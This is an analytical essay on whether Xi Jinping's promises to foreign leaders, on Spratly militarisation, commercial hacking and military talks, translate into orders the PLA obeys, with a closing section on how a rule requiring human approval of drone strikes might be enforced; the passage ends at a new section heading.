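The Spratlys are reefs and islets in the south of the South China Sea. China calls them the Nansha Islands, and its claims overlap with those of the Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia, Brunei and Taiwan. In 2013 China began dredging sand onto seven reefs. The Pentagon estimated that this added more than 3,200 acres of land, according to the South China Morning Post's *Xi personally behind island-building in the South China Sea*.

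Obama told reporters in the Rose Garden that he had raised the building work, and "the militarization of disputed areas", with Xi. Xi then said that the construction did not "target or impact any country" and that "China does not intend to pursue militarization". Xi's words are quoted in the interpreter's English, from The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). The interpreter stumbled over the name of the islands, but Xinhua's *China not to pursue militarization of Nansha Islands in South China Sea* (2015) has the same statement with the name included, so mistranslation can't explain much of what followed.

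The remark surprised many American officials. The two governments issued no joint statement, which had been their practice since 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) on the visit covers ivory, tourism and the oceans off Antarctica but does not mention the Spratlys. A week later Daniel Russel, the State Department's senior official for Asia, said the Americans would discuss with China how to make sure that it was "in no way militarizing" the new land, according to a copy of the same research brief at the National Security Archive. He was trying to turn Xi's remark into a commitment. But *What Are China's Leaders Saying About the South China Sea?*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, points out that Xi never offered to stop building or explained what he meant by militarisation.

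China's foreign ministry came closer to an explanation in October 2015. Its spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, mentioned two new lighthouses and said the construction was mainly for civilians, but that it also included a limited number of "necessary military facilities for defense purposes only". When a reporter asked how China could have military facilities on islands it was not militarising, she said she wondered how the reporter understood the word, according to The Diplomat's *China Won't 'Militarize' the South China Sea* (2015).

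The statement was also limited to the Spratlys, so only China's conduct there can show whether Xi kept his word. He did not name the Paracels, a group further north where China had kept forces for much longer. When news came in early 2016 that the PLA had sent HQ-9 anti-aircraft missiles to the Paracels, many people said Xi had already broken his word. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2016) correctly objected that these critics had confused the two island groups.

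### What China built

By the time Xi spoke, China had mostly finished turning the reefs into islands, and it went on to put up buildings on them. China did its largest dredging between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI 2017), a Washington project that publishes satellite photographs of the region.

A naval patrol aircraft landed on Fiery Cross Reef in April 2016 to collect three sick people. It was the first military aircraft confirmed to have landed on one of the new runways. In December 2016 AMTI found what were probably anti-aircraft guns, or close-range weapons for shooting down cruise missiles, on the three largest outposts. DW reported that they resembled fortifications on the four smaller outposts, so all seven had similar structures.

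The three large bases, on Fiery Cross, Subi and Mischief Reefs, were largely complete by March 2017. Each had radar towers, hangars for 24 combat aircraft (72 in all), and hardened shelters with retractable roofs, which AMTI (2017) thought were for mobile missile launchers. By June, China had added four more shelters at Fiery Cross and was digging four very large underground structures at each reef, probably for munitions. IBTimes UK's *Satellite images reveal China has built new military facilities* quotes a Pentagon measurement that the runways were at least 8,800 feet (about 2,700 metres) long.

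The weapons arrived in 2018. Satellite images showed truck-mounted jamming equipment at Mischief Reef from at least mid-February. In early May, CNBC, citing American intelligence sources, reported that the PLA had put YJ-12B anti-ship missiles and HQ-9B anti-aircraft missiles on all three reefs during exercises in April. AMTI's *An Accounting of China's Deployments to the Spratly Islands* (2018) could not determine whether the missiles had stayed, because satellites cannot see a launcher parked inside a shelter. Admiral John Aquilino, the American commander for the region, flew past the reefs with journalists in 2022. The EurAsian Times' *Shocking Images Of Chinese Military Occupation Of Three Islands* reports that, according to US officials, the reefs held anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles, laser and jamming equipment, and fighter jets.

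The work has continued since. Naval News' *China boosts surveillance over Spratly Islands, says US think tank* (2025) describes new antennas and vehicle-mounted jammers at the same three bases. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) reports that the PLA's fibre-optic cable network now reaches the artificial islands. That connects the islands to the PLA's command system.

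### Three readings of one sentence

American officials generally treat the sentence as a promise that Xi broke. General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in May 2019 that China had "walked away from that commitment", citing runways, ammunition stores and regular deployments of missile defences. The Washington Times (2020) reported that on the fifth anniversary of the Rose Garden statement, the State Department also accused Xi of breaking the promise and cited the anti-ship missiles.

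Mark Valencia, in *China is not the only one 'militarising' the South China Sea*, reads Xi's statement that China did not intend to pursue militarisation as an intention that bound nobody. Intentions can change, and Valencia suggests that this one may have changed because Vietnam put mobile rocket launchers on five of its own islands, within range of the Chinese ones, and because American warships kept sailing close by.

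The wording supports Valencia's argument, but the dates weaken it. Early in 2016 James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, wrote to a senator that China would finish its offensive and defensive facilities in the Spratlys late that year or early the next, which proved about right. So within months of the Rose Garden promise, an outsider knew enough to predict when the programme would end, and China seems unlikely to have planned hangars for 72 fighters from scratch in that time. Vietnam's rockets don't explain why China built the facilities, though they may have affected what the PLA later put in them.

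The third reading, which is China's own and which Valencia also puts forward, is that defensive installations do not count as militarisation. The best support for this reading is that Hua said the islands would have military facilities in October 2015, before nearly all of the construction described above, so China did not invent the argument afterwards. But she also called the facilities limited and necessary, and three air bases with anti-ship missiles are hard to describe that way. A radar can be defensive, as The Diplomat noted at the time, and still help China police its neighbours' airspace.

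Either Xi deceived Obama, or he changed his mind, or he was using a private definition of a common word. These readings differ on how honest he was, but none of them is evidence against his control over the PLA. Such evidence would have to show that Xi meant the promise as Obama understood it and that the PLA built the bases anyway.

### Could the PLA have built the bases without Xi?

Xi almost certainly approved the island building in the South China Sea. It took years, a dredging fleet and a great deal of money, and Party media have given him personal credit for it. In July 2017 *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Party's top academy, wrote that he had "personally made decisions on building islands and consolidating the reefs", according to the South China Morning Post. The PLA's newspaper praised him that week for setting up regular naval patrols in the same sea. Xi cited the island construction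 in his report to the Party congress that autumn, according to the Institute for Maritime and Ocean Affairs' *Xi Jinping and China's maritime policy*.

There is reason to be cautious about this evidence, because party newspapers were crediting Xi with almost everything in the summer before the congress. They praised him for the island-building, which he had started two years before he spoke to Obama, but didn't say that he had approved the missiles. Still, if the PLA had embarrassed him in front of an American president by turning the islands into bases without his knowledge, it would be odd for him to boast about them in the most important speech of his five-year term.

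The PLA probably wanted the bases. Liu Qiuling writes in a Taiwanese military journal that the PLA's navy commander, Wu Shengli, toured the construction sites by warship in September 2014. *What Has Changed in China's South China Sea Policy Under Xi Jinping?* (2021) lists the PLA's institutional priorities among the causes of the policy, along with the change of leader. But if the navy lobbied Xi to pay for the bases and he agreed, it did not disobey him.

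Xi also did not have to rely on the PLA, as the sceptics say he usually does, to learn what it was doing in the Spratlys. Obama had complained to him in person, and from then on anyone could see photographs of the hangars online. If Xi had ordered the PLA not to militarise the reefs, he could have seen that it was disobeying him. He had years to stop the work, but it continued.

This argument is weaker for individual weapons. An officer might have sent missile launchers to the reefs for the April 2018 exercise on his own authority, or under some general permission that Xi had given without thinking about his promise to Obama. But the American press reported the deployment widely within a month, and in 2022 American officials still listed missiles on all three reefs. If Xi did not authorise the first deployment, he seems to have accepted it quickly.

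The Spratly pledge did cover the military, since "militarisation" can hardly refer to anyone else, though Xi left the scope of the word open. There is no sign that the pledge became an order. The PLA was evidently ordered to build, and its units did so on schedule. Foreigners could see what was built, except for whatever was under the retractable roofs.

### The hacking agreement

The promise on commercial hacking, made the same day, was a negotiated text. By 2015 American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers, many of them in the PLA, were breaking into companies to steal designs and business plans. In 2012, for example, the state oil company CNOOC asked Chinese military intelligence for information about American oil and gas firms to strengthen its position in negotiations, according to a later US trade investigation described in The Strategist's *Careful what you wish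 for*. The Third Department of the PLA's former General Staff Department did most of this kind of work.

Under the agreement, neither country's government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking if the intent was to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The word "knowingly" lets a government disown hackers it says it had not heard of. The condition about intent means that the agreement does not cover ordinary espionage. The PLA may steal the plans of a fighter jet in order to shoot it down, but not so that a Chinese firm can sell a cheaper copy. The hacking looks identical from outside because the two cases differ only in what happens to the files afterwards.

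It is unclear whether the promise covered the PLA. The text refers to each country's "government", and Time's *China's President Xi Jinping Pledges to Work With the U.S* reports that three days earlier in Seattle Xi had promised that "the Chinese government" would not engage in commercial theft in any form. Since the PLA belongs to the Party, a determined lawyer could argue that Xi had promised nothing on its behalf. But Beijing usually responds to foreign accusations of hacking by denying the hacking, so it doesn't need that argument. The Americans obviously thought the PLA was included, since they had charged five of its officers with this offence the year before.

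The arrangements for carrying out the deal are more revealing than the word "government". The two sides set up a twice-yearly dialogue on cybercrime and a hotline. China was to send officials from its ministries of Public Security, State Security and Justice and from its internet regulator. The list does not include the PLA or the Ministry of National Defense, although the visit also covered military business. The fact sheet mentions new annexes to two agreements between the defence establishments, on encounters between aircraft and on crisis communication. So the PLA had its own channel to the Americans, but the two governments did not use it for the hacking agreement, even though the agreement concerned something the PLA did.

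At the press conference Obama said the question now was "are words followed by actions?" He said Xi had told him that he could not guarantee the behaviour of every one of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this but hoped Xi would show that the state was not sponsoring the thefts. When the two met again that November, Obama was still pressing for "full adherence", according to the White House's *Readout of the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2015).

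### FireEye's count

The best public evidence on whether the hacking stopped is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye was an American security company that businesses hired to investigate break-ins and monitor their networks. In its records from early 2013 to mid-2016, it identified 72 groups of hackers that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It counted 262 networks that these groups had broken into, 182 of them at American organisations and 80 in other countries.

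Monthly break-ins fell from more than 60 in February 2013 and more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five by May 2016, according to figures drawn together from CyberCureME's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply since mid-2014, researchers say* and FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). After the agreement, FireEye saw 13 groups breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. An analyst at the company told FCW that it had been tracking 60 to 70 groups in 2013.

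There are several reasons to be careful with these figures. They come from FireEye's customers, who are not a random sample. They also omit break-ins that nobody noticed, and Chinese hackers had good reason to hide better once American prosecutors were naming them. The monthly numbers are far too large to count only new break-ins, since the total over more than three years was 262. They must include intrusions still under way. One group, for example, was in and out of the same software company from December 2012 to March 2016. Companies often discover intrusions many months late, so the last few points on FireEye's graph, for spring 2016, are probably too low.

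None of this could plausibly explain a 90 per cent fall over two years. FireEye also had no commercial reason to announce that there were fewer Chinese hackers, because it sold protection against them.

FireEye could not establish whether the remaining break-ins violated the agreement. In several 2016 cases, the hackers planted a backdoor in the network but took nothing that FireEye could see. In others, they collected files on navigation software or on technology used in US military projects, which could be as useful to a manufacturer as to a navy. Laura Galante, FireEye's head of threat intelligence, told Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) that it was difficult to know whether an intruder worked for the state and whether his motive was economic. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) cited security executives and government advisers who said that China appeared to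 be keeping its word. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*, a fuller version of the same story, reported that a senior Obama administration official was not ready to say so.

### Why the PLA's hacking fell

FireEye's most important finding is that the decline began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before Xi and Obama reached their agreement in September 2015, so the agreement can't have caused it.

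The most obvious possible cause of the decline is the US Justice Department's indictment of five PLA officers on 19 May 2014 for stealing secrets from American companies. It was the first time the department had charged a foreign government's personnel with commercial hacking. Nobody expected the five to appear in court, and many Americans thought the charges were pointless. But April 2014 was one of the months with more than 70 intrusions on FireEye's graph, and the numbers began to drop soon after the indictment. *Following U.S. indictments, China shifts commercial hacking away from military* (2015), in The Washington Post, cites current and former US officials who said that the PLA had scaled back its commercial theft after the charges and had not substantially resumed it by November 2015. These officials had access to intelligence that FireEye lacked, but they also worked, or had worked,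 for the government whose policy they were praising.

The threat of sanctions explains the agreement better than it explains the original decline. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let him freeze the property of foreign hackers. By late August the press was reporting that his administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. A week before Xi's visit, Obama told American business leaders that he was preparing measures that would put significant strains on the relationship. Geller, a cybersecurity reporter, writes that Beijing accepted the deal when it faced sanctions just before the summit. FireEye recorded a further drop before Xi arrived, and thought China might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity.

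Xi also had his own reasons to curb commercial hacking. FireEye points to his campaign against officials and officers who used state resources for their own ends, and it expected his military reform to end unauthorised hacking. A PLA hacker who steals for an oil company, perhaps for a fee, isn't preparing for war and may be corrupt. On 31 December 2015, as part of that reform, Xi moved the PLA's hackers into a new Strategic Support Force. The move came too late to have started the decline in hacking, but it may have kept the numbers low by changing the hackers' mission and disrupting their offices.

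These explanations imply different things about Xi's promise, and the dates only partly help to tell them apart. By September 2015 the PLA was already doing much less of what Xi was about to forbid. He may have given it an order that autumn, which would have been easy to obey. He may have given one in the summer of 2014, because of the indictment, and then offered Obama something he had already decided on. Or the officers in charge may have stopped by themselves after seeing their colleagues on FBI posters. FireEye found no coordinated shift among the groups it followed, and one was still breaking into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools in June 2016. This is evidence against a single order that everyone obeyed, but it doesn't rule out an order to the PLA, because FireEye didn't think all 72 groups worked for the state.

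The answers to the four questions are less clear here than in the Spratlys. The agreement probably covered the PLA, but nobody outside China has produced an order telling it to comply. PLA units behaved more or less as such an order would have required, both before and after the agreement might have led to one. A private company and the US intelligence agencies could both see that something had changed, but not why.

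### The work moves to another ministry

By November 2015, American officials were telling the Washington Post that China was shifting its commercial hacking from the military to a civilian agency. In February 2016 CrowdStrike, another American security company, had more evidence of civilian spies and police breaking into foreign healthcare and technology firms to help China's economy, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The most important civilian agency was the Ministry of State Security, China's main foreign intelligence service and one of the bodies it had just sent to the new dialogue on cybercrime.

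Mozur and Buckley attribute the change to Xi himself in *China's spies for hire*, a New York Times report. They write that he moved responsibility for hacking from the PLA to the ministry after a series of sloppy attacks and the military's reorganisation. If they are right, Xi did control what the PLA's hackers did, and he used that control to get better hackers.

In autumn 2018 American prosecutors unsealed charges against ten Chinese nationals in a case centred on the Ministry of State Security, to which the hacking had moved (Lyngaas 2018, *DOJ indictment spotlights China's civilian intel agency*). That December they charged two more men over a campaign that had reached companies in at least twelve countries through the firms that managed those companies' computers. On the same day US officials openly accused China of violating the 2015 agreement (Volz, O'Keeffe and Davis 2018, *U.S. Charges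 China Intelligence Officers Over Hacking Companies and Agencies*). Indictments are only accusations, and China denies them all. But the experts Geller consulted also thought that theft had returned to its earlier pace as trade relations worsened under Donald Trump, and that it had spread to technology with both civilian and military uses.

The hacking has since moved again, this time out of the government. In March 2025 the United States charged a group of hackers who had allegedly spent years stealing data, much of it from defence contractors, and selling it to customers with ties to the Chinese government, according to NCIS's *Joint Investigation Leads to Indictments of Chinese Nationals for Computer Hacking Campaign* (2025). Such a business is well suited to avoiding a rule about what governments "knowingly support", because the hacker chooses the target and the official who later buys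 the files can say he never asked for the theft.

The PLA never stopped hacking and had never promised to. It gave up commercial hacking, the part of its hacking least related to its military role. Its Cyberspace Force, which has reported directly to the CMC since the Strategic Support Force was dissolved in 2024, targets foreign military networks and the infrastructure that American forces would need in a war.

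### Control and intent

A leader's promise may fail because he wanted his forces to keep it but could not make them, which is a failure of control, or because he could have made them but did not want to, which is a lack of intent. Foreign observers who see missiles deployed despite the promise cannot tell from the deployment alone which of these happened.

The remedies are different, though. If a leader cannot control the military, a foreign government might reasonably help him by sharing satellite images, asking for inspections, and insisting that the generals attend the talks. These steps are wasted if the leader does not intend to keep the promise. In that case, only threats or an offer of something in return are likely to help, by changing what he wants.

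The Spratly case is about as clear an example of missing intent as one could find. Xi took credit for the islands, had independent means of learning what was on them, and let the work continue for years after foreigners objected. This evidence matters because it would be circular to infer from the bases' existence alone that he wanted them.

Hacking is stronger evidence for the optimists than the South China Sea, but it is still weak. The PLA did what Xi had promised, but he had at least two other reasons to want that result, American pressure and his own plans for the army, so the promise itself may have made no difference. Commercial theft later returned under the Ministry of State Security. Xi may have moved the work there and never meant to end it. Or he may have meant to end it, but local offices of the ministry and their contractors carried on because Chinese companies still wanted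 the secrets and would pay for them. Mozur and Buckley's account supports the first explanation. The second is more plausible than it is usually considered, because even the hackers' employers may have had trouble following what they did. Security researchers told The Wall Street Journal (2014) that it was unclear how these groups got their orders, and a former US official recalled from talks with China that there was "not complete knowledge of what's going on", though he did not make clear whose knowledge he meant.

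Neither case shows the PLA defying Xi over a promise to a foreigner, which gives some support to the view that he controls it. But a serious limit on military AI would require him to make the PLA give up something that both he and his officers want to keep, and neither case shows him doing that.

For anyone drafting such a limit, the move from the PLA to the ministry also shows that an activity can shift to another organisation when only one is under pressure. The 2015 agreement named an activity, but the pressure behind it fell on the PLA. The indictment had named PLA officers, and private researchers had published a PLA unit's number and described its methods. China still wanted foreign technology as much as before, and it had a second agency with the right skills and no officers under indictment. Xi gave up little by moving the work there, and the move drew public attention away from the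 PLA.

AI work would be at least as easy to move outside the PLA. Many of the people who write targeting software or build drones work for companies and universities, and Xi does not control them through the military chain of command. Even if he kept a promise that the PLA would not develop some kind of autonomous weapon, a company could develop it and keep it ready until the PLA asked for it. A pledge that no Chinese organisation would build the weapon would close that gap, but the CMC could not enforce it without the civilian ministries, and foreign governments would have many more organisations to monitor.

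## Orders the PLA carried out: ending paid services and resuming military talks

In early 2016 Xi, through the CMC, ordered the PLA to stop selling services to civilians, which had earned its units money for some thirty years. By mid-2018 the PLA reported that most of these sales had ended. This shows Xi making the PLA give up something its officers wanted to keep more clearly than either of the 2015 promises does. Because the order was domestic, it can't show whether a promise to a foreigner becomes an order, but it is the best public evidence of how the PLA responds to an order that many officers had reason to ignore.

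The other order the PLA carried out did come from an agreement with a foreign leader. In November 2023, Xi agreed with Joe Biden to reopen talks between the Chinese and American militaries. Their top generals spoke five weeks later, though the PLA gave up very little by talking.

### What the PLA had for sale

The PLA went into business in the mid-1980s to make up for a sharp budget cut under Deng Xiaoping. Thirty years later its units ran hotels and kindergartens. They also treated civilian patients, leased out warehouses, and hired out construction companies and song-and-dance troupes, according to the Hoover Institution's *PLA Divestiture 2.0*. Economists estimated that nine in ten patients at military hospitals were civilians. Many barracks were in city centres, so units could rent out their street-front buildings as shops. The rents were high and the money was hard to trace, according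 to *Cessation of paid services by the Chinese military*, on Kris Yotam's wiki.

Some of the paid services were defensible, because military hospitals were short of funds and their surgeons needed patients to practise on in peacetime. But businesses tied to top PLA officials sometimes escaped crackdowns, according to experts cited by Chan in *Hotels and resorts owned by Chinese military enjoyed 'protection'*. Hu Jintao had tried to restrain the trade in 2009 with eleven new measures and a supervisory group.

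### The order of 2016

The CMC's first step was a survey of paid services across the whole military, which it started in April 2015. In May it opened a complaints website on the military's internal network. Without such a survey, units could have closed the businesses Beijing knew about and kept the rest.

The order followed in an early 2016 circular that gave the PLA three years to end all paid services, according to Xinhua's *China terminates paid services in military* (2016). In May the CMC chose 17 units to go first and work out how to do it, China Daily's *New rule targets military corruption* (2016) reported. The timing was good because the public was furious about the death of Wei Zexi, a student who had received an experimental cancer treatment at a military hospital in Beijing.

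A professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology explained the stages for ending these services in Shine's *China to terminate all military paid services by 2018*. The PLA had to end paid services in ten fields, including nurseries, publishing, storage and driving lessons, by June 2017. It had until June 2018 to end those in property rental, farm produce, accommodation, medical care and scientific research, presumably because they involved more money and civilians.

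Civilian authorities did much of the work of ending paid services. Closing a hotel meant breaking leases, settling debts and finding other work for the staff, which a regiment cannot do alone. Twenty-six central government departments worked on the campaign with nine CMC agencies. In June 2018 the general offices of the Party, the State Council and the CMC issued a joint circular that made central and local governments share responsibility for the result, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military phases out profit-making contract work* (2018). Inspectors also visited units to check whether the services had stopped and whether employees had received fair compensation, and anyone, soldier or civilian, could report a violation by hotline or email.

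The joint circular also put the vacated land and buildings under the CMC's management. This was probably the most effective part of the design, because a commander who had closed his guesthouse to satisfy inspectors no longer controlled the building and could not easily reopen it later.

### How much of the trade ended

Zhao (2018), in *China's military has halted most commercial activities*, reported that the PLA had ended 100,000 of its 106,000 commercial programmes, or about 94 per cent, by the end of June 2018. The figure came from the PLA department in charge of the campaign, so the PLA was assessing its own performance. It also counts all programmes equally, though one might be a kiosk and another a large hospital. The remaining 6,000 were "sensitive and complicated", in the official phrase quoted in Bloomberg's *Xi Orders China's Military to Get Out of Kindergarten Business* (2018).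 They may well have earned much more than 6 per cent of the income.

China's 2019 defence white paper, in a copy posted by Koolearn (2022), declared that the armed forces had achieved the goal of withdrawing from business, but it still used the June 2018 figure of 94 per cent. No better figure seems to have followed. In July 2019, Vice-Premier Han Zheng said the work was "basically completed" and called for further efforts to resolve disputes, according to China's State Council. Xinhua's English headline that week announced completion, but its Chinese article described the remaining work as "formidable and arduous", a phrase that SinoInsider's *The 'dead' Hong Kong extradition bill and the CCP factional struggle* (2019) highlighted.

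The campaign to end paid services finished a few months late at most. Its deadline slipped from June 2018 to December, but the original three years ran until early 2019. SinoInsider, a newsletter hostile to the Party, concludes from the delay that officers were resisting strongly and that Xi's control was weaker than it looked, but ending 106,000 arrangements with civilian tenants and creditors would be slow even if every officer cooperated. There was probably some resistance. China Daily (2020) reported that in early 2020 the CMC published rules to close loopholes in dealings between soldiers and civilians. The rules banned 13 activities, including taking money or securities from outside organisations.

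Hospitals were the largest exception, and the defence ministry acknowledged it publicly. Within weeks of the 2016 circular, a ministry spokesman said that military hospitals would go on treating civilians under "a new model", according to Sixth Tone. The new model capped beds and limited the hiring of civilian doctors, which kept the hospitals from growing.

If military hospitals were taking fewer civilians, nearby civilian hospitals should have had to expand. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spillover effects of military healthcare reform on civilian hospitals in China*. They used 59,174 purchasing records of civilian public hospitals from 2015 to 2021 to compare cities that had many military hospitals with cities that had few or none. In 2020, each additional military hospital in a city was associated with about 43 per cent more purchasing by the city's civilian hospitals,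 relative to less exposed cities.

The size of that estimate is doubtful. The biggest effect coincides with the first year of Covid-19, and cities with military hospitals may simply have bought more during the pandemic because they had, on average, twice the population of the other cities and nearly five times as many top-tier hospitals. However, purchases for specialties in which military hospitals are strong, such as trauma care, had already risen in 2018 and 2019, which fits the schedule of the ban and is hard to attribute to the pandemic. The purchasing data are also the only evidence here that did not come from the PLA.

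### Jiang Zemin's order of 1998

Xi was finishing a job that Jiang Zemin had started. On 22 July 1998 Jiang, then the CMC's chairman, ordered the PLA to give up commercial activities, and China declared the job done by 15 December. But the PLA handed over about 5,000 businesses and kept about 10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Military-Owned Businesses* (2001). The order was aimed mainly at the large conglomerates, and even there it had exceptions: the air force kept an airline, the PLA kept some telecommunications companies, and the arms-dealing parts of the Poly Group, the PLA's most profitable company, moved to the General Armament Department. Some of the remaining commercial activity continued under the name "paid services".

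Mulvenon (2001), in *PLA Divestiture and Civil-Military Relations*, finds that senior commanders and combat units mostly supported the order because they were tired of corruption and wanted to train for war. Logistics officers and the regional commands resisted it because they stood to lose income. Some units handed over their bankrupt companies and hid the profitable ones. Others reclassified a company as non-military or transferred it to an officer's relatives. In early 1999 an audit found that the military had held back about 15 per cent of its businesses. The Los Angeles Times article *Military Has Given Up Businesses, China Says* (December 1998) quoted the specialist Tai Ming Cheung as saying that a few dozen officials in Beijing were in charge of thousands of companies.

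The PLA also wanted compensation for closing its companies, but its logistics department had understated their profits for years to keep their taxes low. Before the order, the department told the government that the companies earned 3.5 billion yuan a year, about 420 million dollars at the time, while Cheung put the figure at one to three billion dollars. The government, which knew the profits only from the PLA's false accounts, accepted this figure and added only about 3 billion yuan to the 1999 budget as compensation. Officers complained that the civilians had duped them.

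Xi's campaign went further than Jiang's, but the PLA's obedience to the two men differed less than the official account suggests. Both got most of what they asked for within about two years, and in both cases officials were still calling the work "basically" complete after that. The main difference is that Xi asked for much more. He also gave his order just after abolishing the general departments, which had owned the largest companies under Jiang and would have been the strongest defenders of the military's businesses.

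### Woodside and the resumption of talks

Beijing suspended military contacts with the United States within days of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. Xi and Biden agreed to restore them when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The agreement covered senior leaders and theatre commanders, according to the U.S. Air Force, and an American official told PBS that it would probably extend to the people who steer the ships. Xi confirmed the agreement in his statement after the meeting, so there was no dispute like the one that followed Shenzhen.

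The White House had expected no progress without Xi. One of its officials told Breaking Defense (2023) that "we needed a signal from the very top". But Jacob Stokes, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, warned in Tandon (2023), *US sees wins in China summit but tumultuous year looms*, that the two sides often agree to talk "and then the meetings never happen".

This time the military talks did resume. On 21 December General Charles Brown, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke to General Liu Zhenli, head of the CMC's Joint Staff Department. A Pentagon spokesman said the call was part of carrying out what the presidents had announced, according to SpaceWar. The annual defence policy talks resumed at the Pentagon in January 2024, Breaking Defense (2024) reported. On 3 and 4 April officers met in Hawaii to discuss safety at sea and in the air, according to the Los Angeles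 Times' *U.S.-China military talks on air and maritime safety resume* (2024). The U.S. Air Force's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety* says they reviewed specific incidents from recent years.

Talks between theatre commanders took longer to resume. In his December call, Brown was still asking for the American commander in the Pacific to speak with the heads of China's Eastern and Southern Theatre Commands, according to Radio Free Asia's *Top US and Chinese generals resume talks* (2023).

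The theatre commanders probably did not cause the delay. Important exchanges with foreigners reportedly need the chairman's approval, and Beijing had been refusing this channel since well before Pelosi's trip. In October 2023 Admiral John Aquilino, then the American commander, told reporters he had been requesting it for "going on two and a half years", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

On the four questions, this is the clearest case so far. The pledge named the military. Nobody has published an order, but PLA officers who had not been taking American calls began taking them, which the Americans could observe directly. Still, no PLA officer lost money, weapons or freedom of action by attending a meeting in Hawaii, and the PLA had dropped the same contacts just as readily in 2022. Foreign governments that rely on Xi's direct command to open a channel have to accept that he can close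 it quickly. The crisis-communication memorandum that the two militaries are negotiating in 2026 will have the same weakness unless it attaches consequences to closing the channel.

### Did the PLA fly more safely?

The Americans wanted the talks mainly because of how Chinese fighters were intercepting their aircraft. Intercepting a foreign aircraft, which means flying up to it to identify or escort it, is routine, but a pilot can make it dangerous by passing a few metres away or releasing flares in its path. The Pentagon counted more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of American aircraft in the region from autumn 2021 to autumn 2023. According to a news report carried by Tegna, that was more than in the whole previous decade, though officials declined to call most of them "unsafe", a term they keep for the worst cases.

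There seems to be no published count for the two years after Woodside to compare with the 180. Lloyd Austin, then the US defence secretary, would not predict that the change of tone would affect the PLA's conduct, according to Defence Connect's *US Defense Secretary 'encouraged' by fallout of Biden-Xi meeting*.

If the intercepts did fall, the talks are only one possible reason. A month before the summit, the Pentagon had released photographs and video of the worst encounters, which may have embarrassed Beijing. Xi may also have wanted calmer relations that winter for economic reasons. The number of intercepts counted as risky also depends on how often American aircraft fly near China and on what officials choose to call risky. The PLA may also have moved its pressure elsewhere, since at the January 2024 talks the Americans complained about China's repeated harassment of Philippine ships.

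A fall in intercepts would still support the optimists' view that Beijing controls them. When the Pentagon released the footage, officials described the intercepts as a centralised and concerted campaign, according to the U.S. Air Force. If they were right, Beijing could stop the campaign whenever it liked, and we would expect a sudden drop after a summit. But that would also mean the 180 intercepts were Beijing's policy. Stokes made a similar objection at the time, saying that talks help with accidents but that the main problem was PLA behaviour that looked intentional.

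### What made the orders enforceable

The ban on paid services worked about as well as any order to a large army could, in large part because of the kind of order it was. It prohibited specific activities that a unit either was or wasn't doing, such as renting a building to a shopkeeper, and it set a deadline for each field. Anyone who walked past the shop could see the result. Some of the people checking had nothing to gain from a false report, because the inspectors came from outside the unit and any tenant or patient could call the hotline.

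The last of these was the weakest. The PLA compiled the national total, and the CMC, which sent inspectors, also wanted to announce success. Jiang's 1998 campaign shows the risk of using few outside inspectors and relying on accounts controlled by the people under inspection.

Resuming the military talks required less oversight than ending paid services. The talks had no deadline, and the contacts resumed one at a time. No inspector was needed to check that the PLA was meeting with the Americans, because the Americans would know whether a meeting had taken place.

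Both orders also suited the PLA's main purpose. Combat officers had wanted the army to give up its businesses since the 1990s, and Xi could tell them that closing its hotels would make the army readier to fight. That argument is harder to make for limits on AI.

### A rule that a person must approve each strike

Suppose Xi decided to give the Shenzhen understanding some content, and the CMC ordered that no PLA drone may attack a target until a person has approved that attack. How much of the enforcement system that closed the hotels could the CMC use for this order?

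The CMC could name the required action, such as an officer approving each strike, but it would have to define that action carefully. An officer who presses a button once to approve a list of forty targets has arguably approved each strike. If the software shows him one target every two seconds and he presses the button every time, he has certainly approved each one, but with almost no judgment of his own. A usable order would have to say what the officer must see, how long he must have, and what the drone does if he doesn't respond. A diplomatic text will probably leave out these technical details, but without them a unit could comply fully without changing how it operates.

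The CMC could easily set a deadline for equipment. It could announce that from a certain date it will buy only drones with an approval step, and that units must modify their older drones within two years, starting with a few pilot units as it did in 2016. Keeping the rule in force would be harder than keeping a guesthouse closed, because the CMC can't take the drones away as it could the building. A skilled technician could remove the approval step with a software update at the start of a war.

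The comparison fails mainly because compliance would not be visible. A drone that waits for approval before attacking looks exactly like one that doesn't, and in peacetime neither attacks anybody. Inspectors inside the PLA could partly check compliance by turning up at an exercise without warning, jamming the radio link between a drone and its operator, and seeing whether the drone still attacks the practice target. They could also compare the drone's records with the operator's. Foreign governments could do none of this unless China invited them, and Xi's officers would have good reason to refuse, because an enemy could use the results of a jamming test to learn how to defeat the drone.

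It would also be difficult to find a disinterested inspector. The CMC's discipline inspectors don't answer to the drone units, but they are trained to find bribes. The engineers who could read the software mostly work for the companies that sell it or the department that bought it. Civilian ministries, which did so much to end paid services, have no role in inspecting targeting systems. Nor is there an outsider who deals with the unit every day and would notice a violation, as tenants and patients could with paid services. The operator is the closest substitute. A confidential line for reporting that his unit had switched off the approval step would cost little, and the PLA has run such lines before, but he would be informing on a commander whose unit had just done well in an exercise.

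Xi could make such an order easier to obey by compensating the PLA. The PLA accepted the loss of its companies in 1998 partly because it expected a bigger budget in return. The natural compensation for a drone unit under an approval rule is money for radio links that are harder to jam. If the CMC bought those links when it issued the rule, officers would have less reason to evade the rule, and foreign intelligence agencies might at least be able to see the purchases.

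## When the PLA acted and China's leaders seemed surprised
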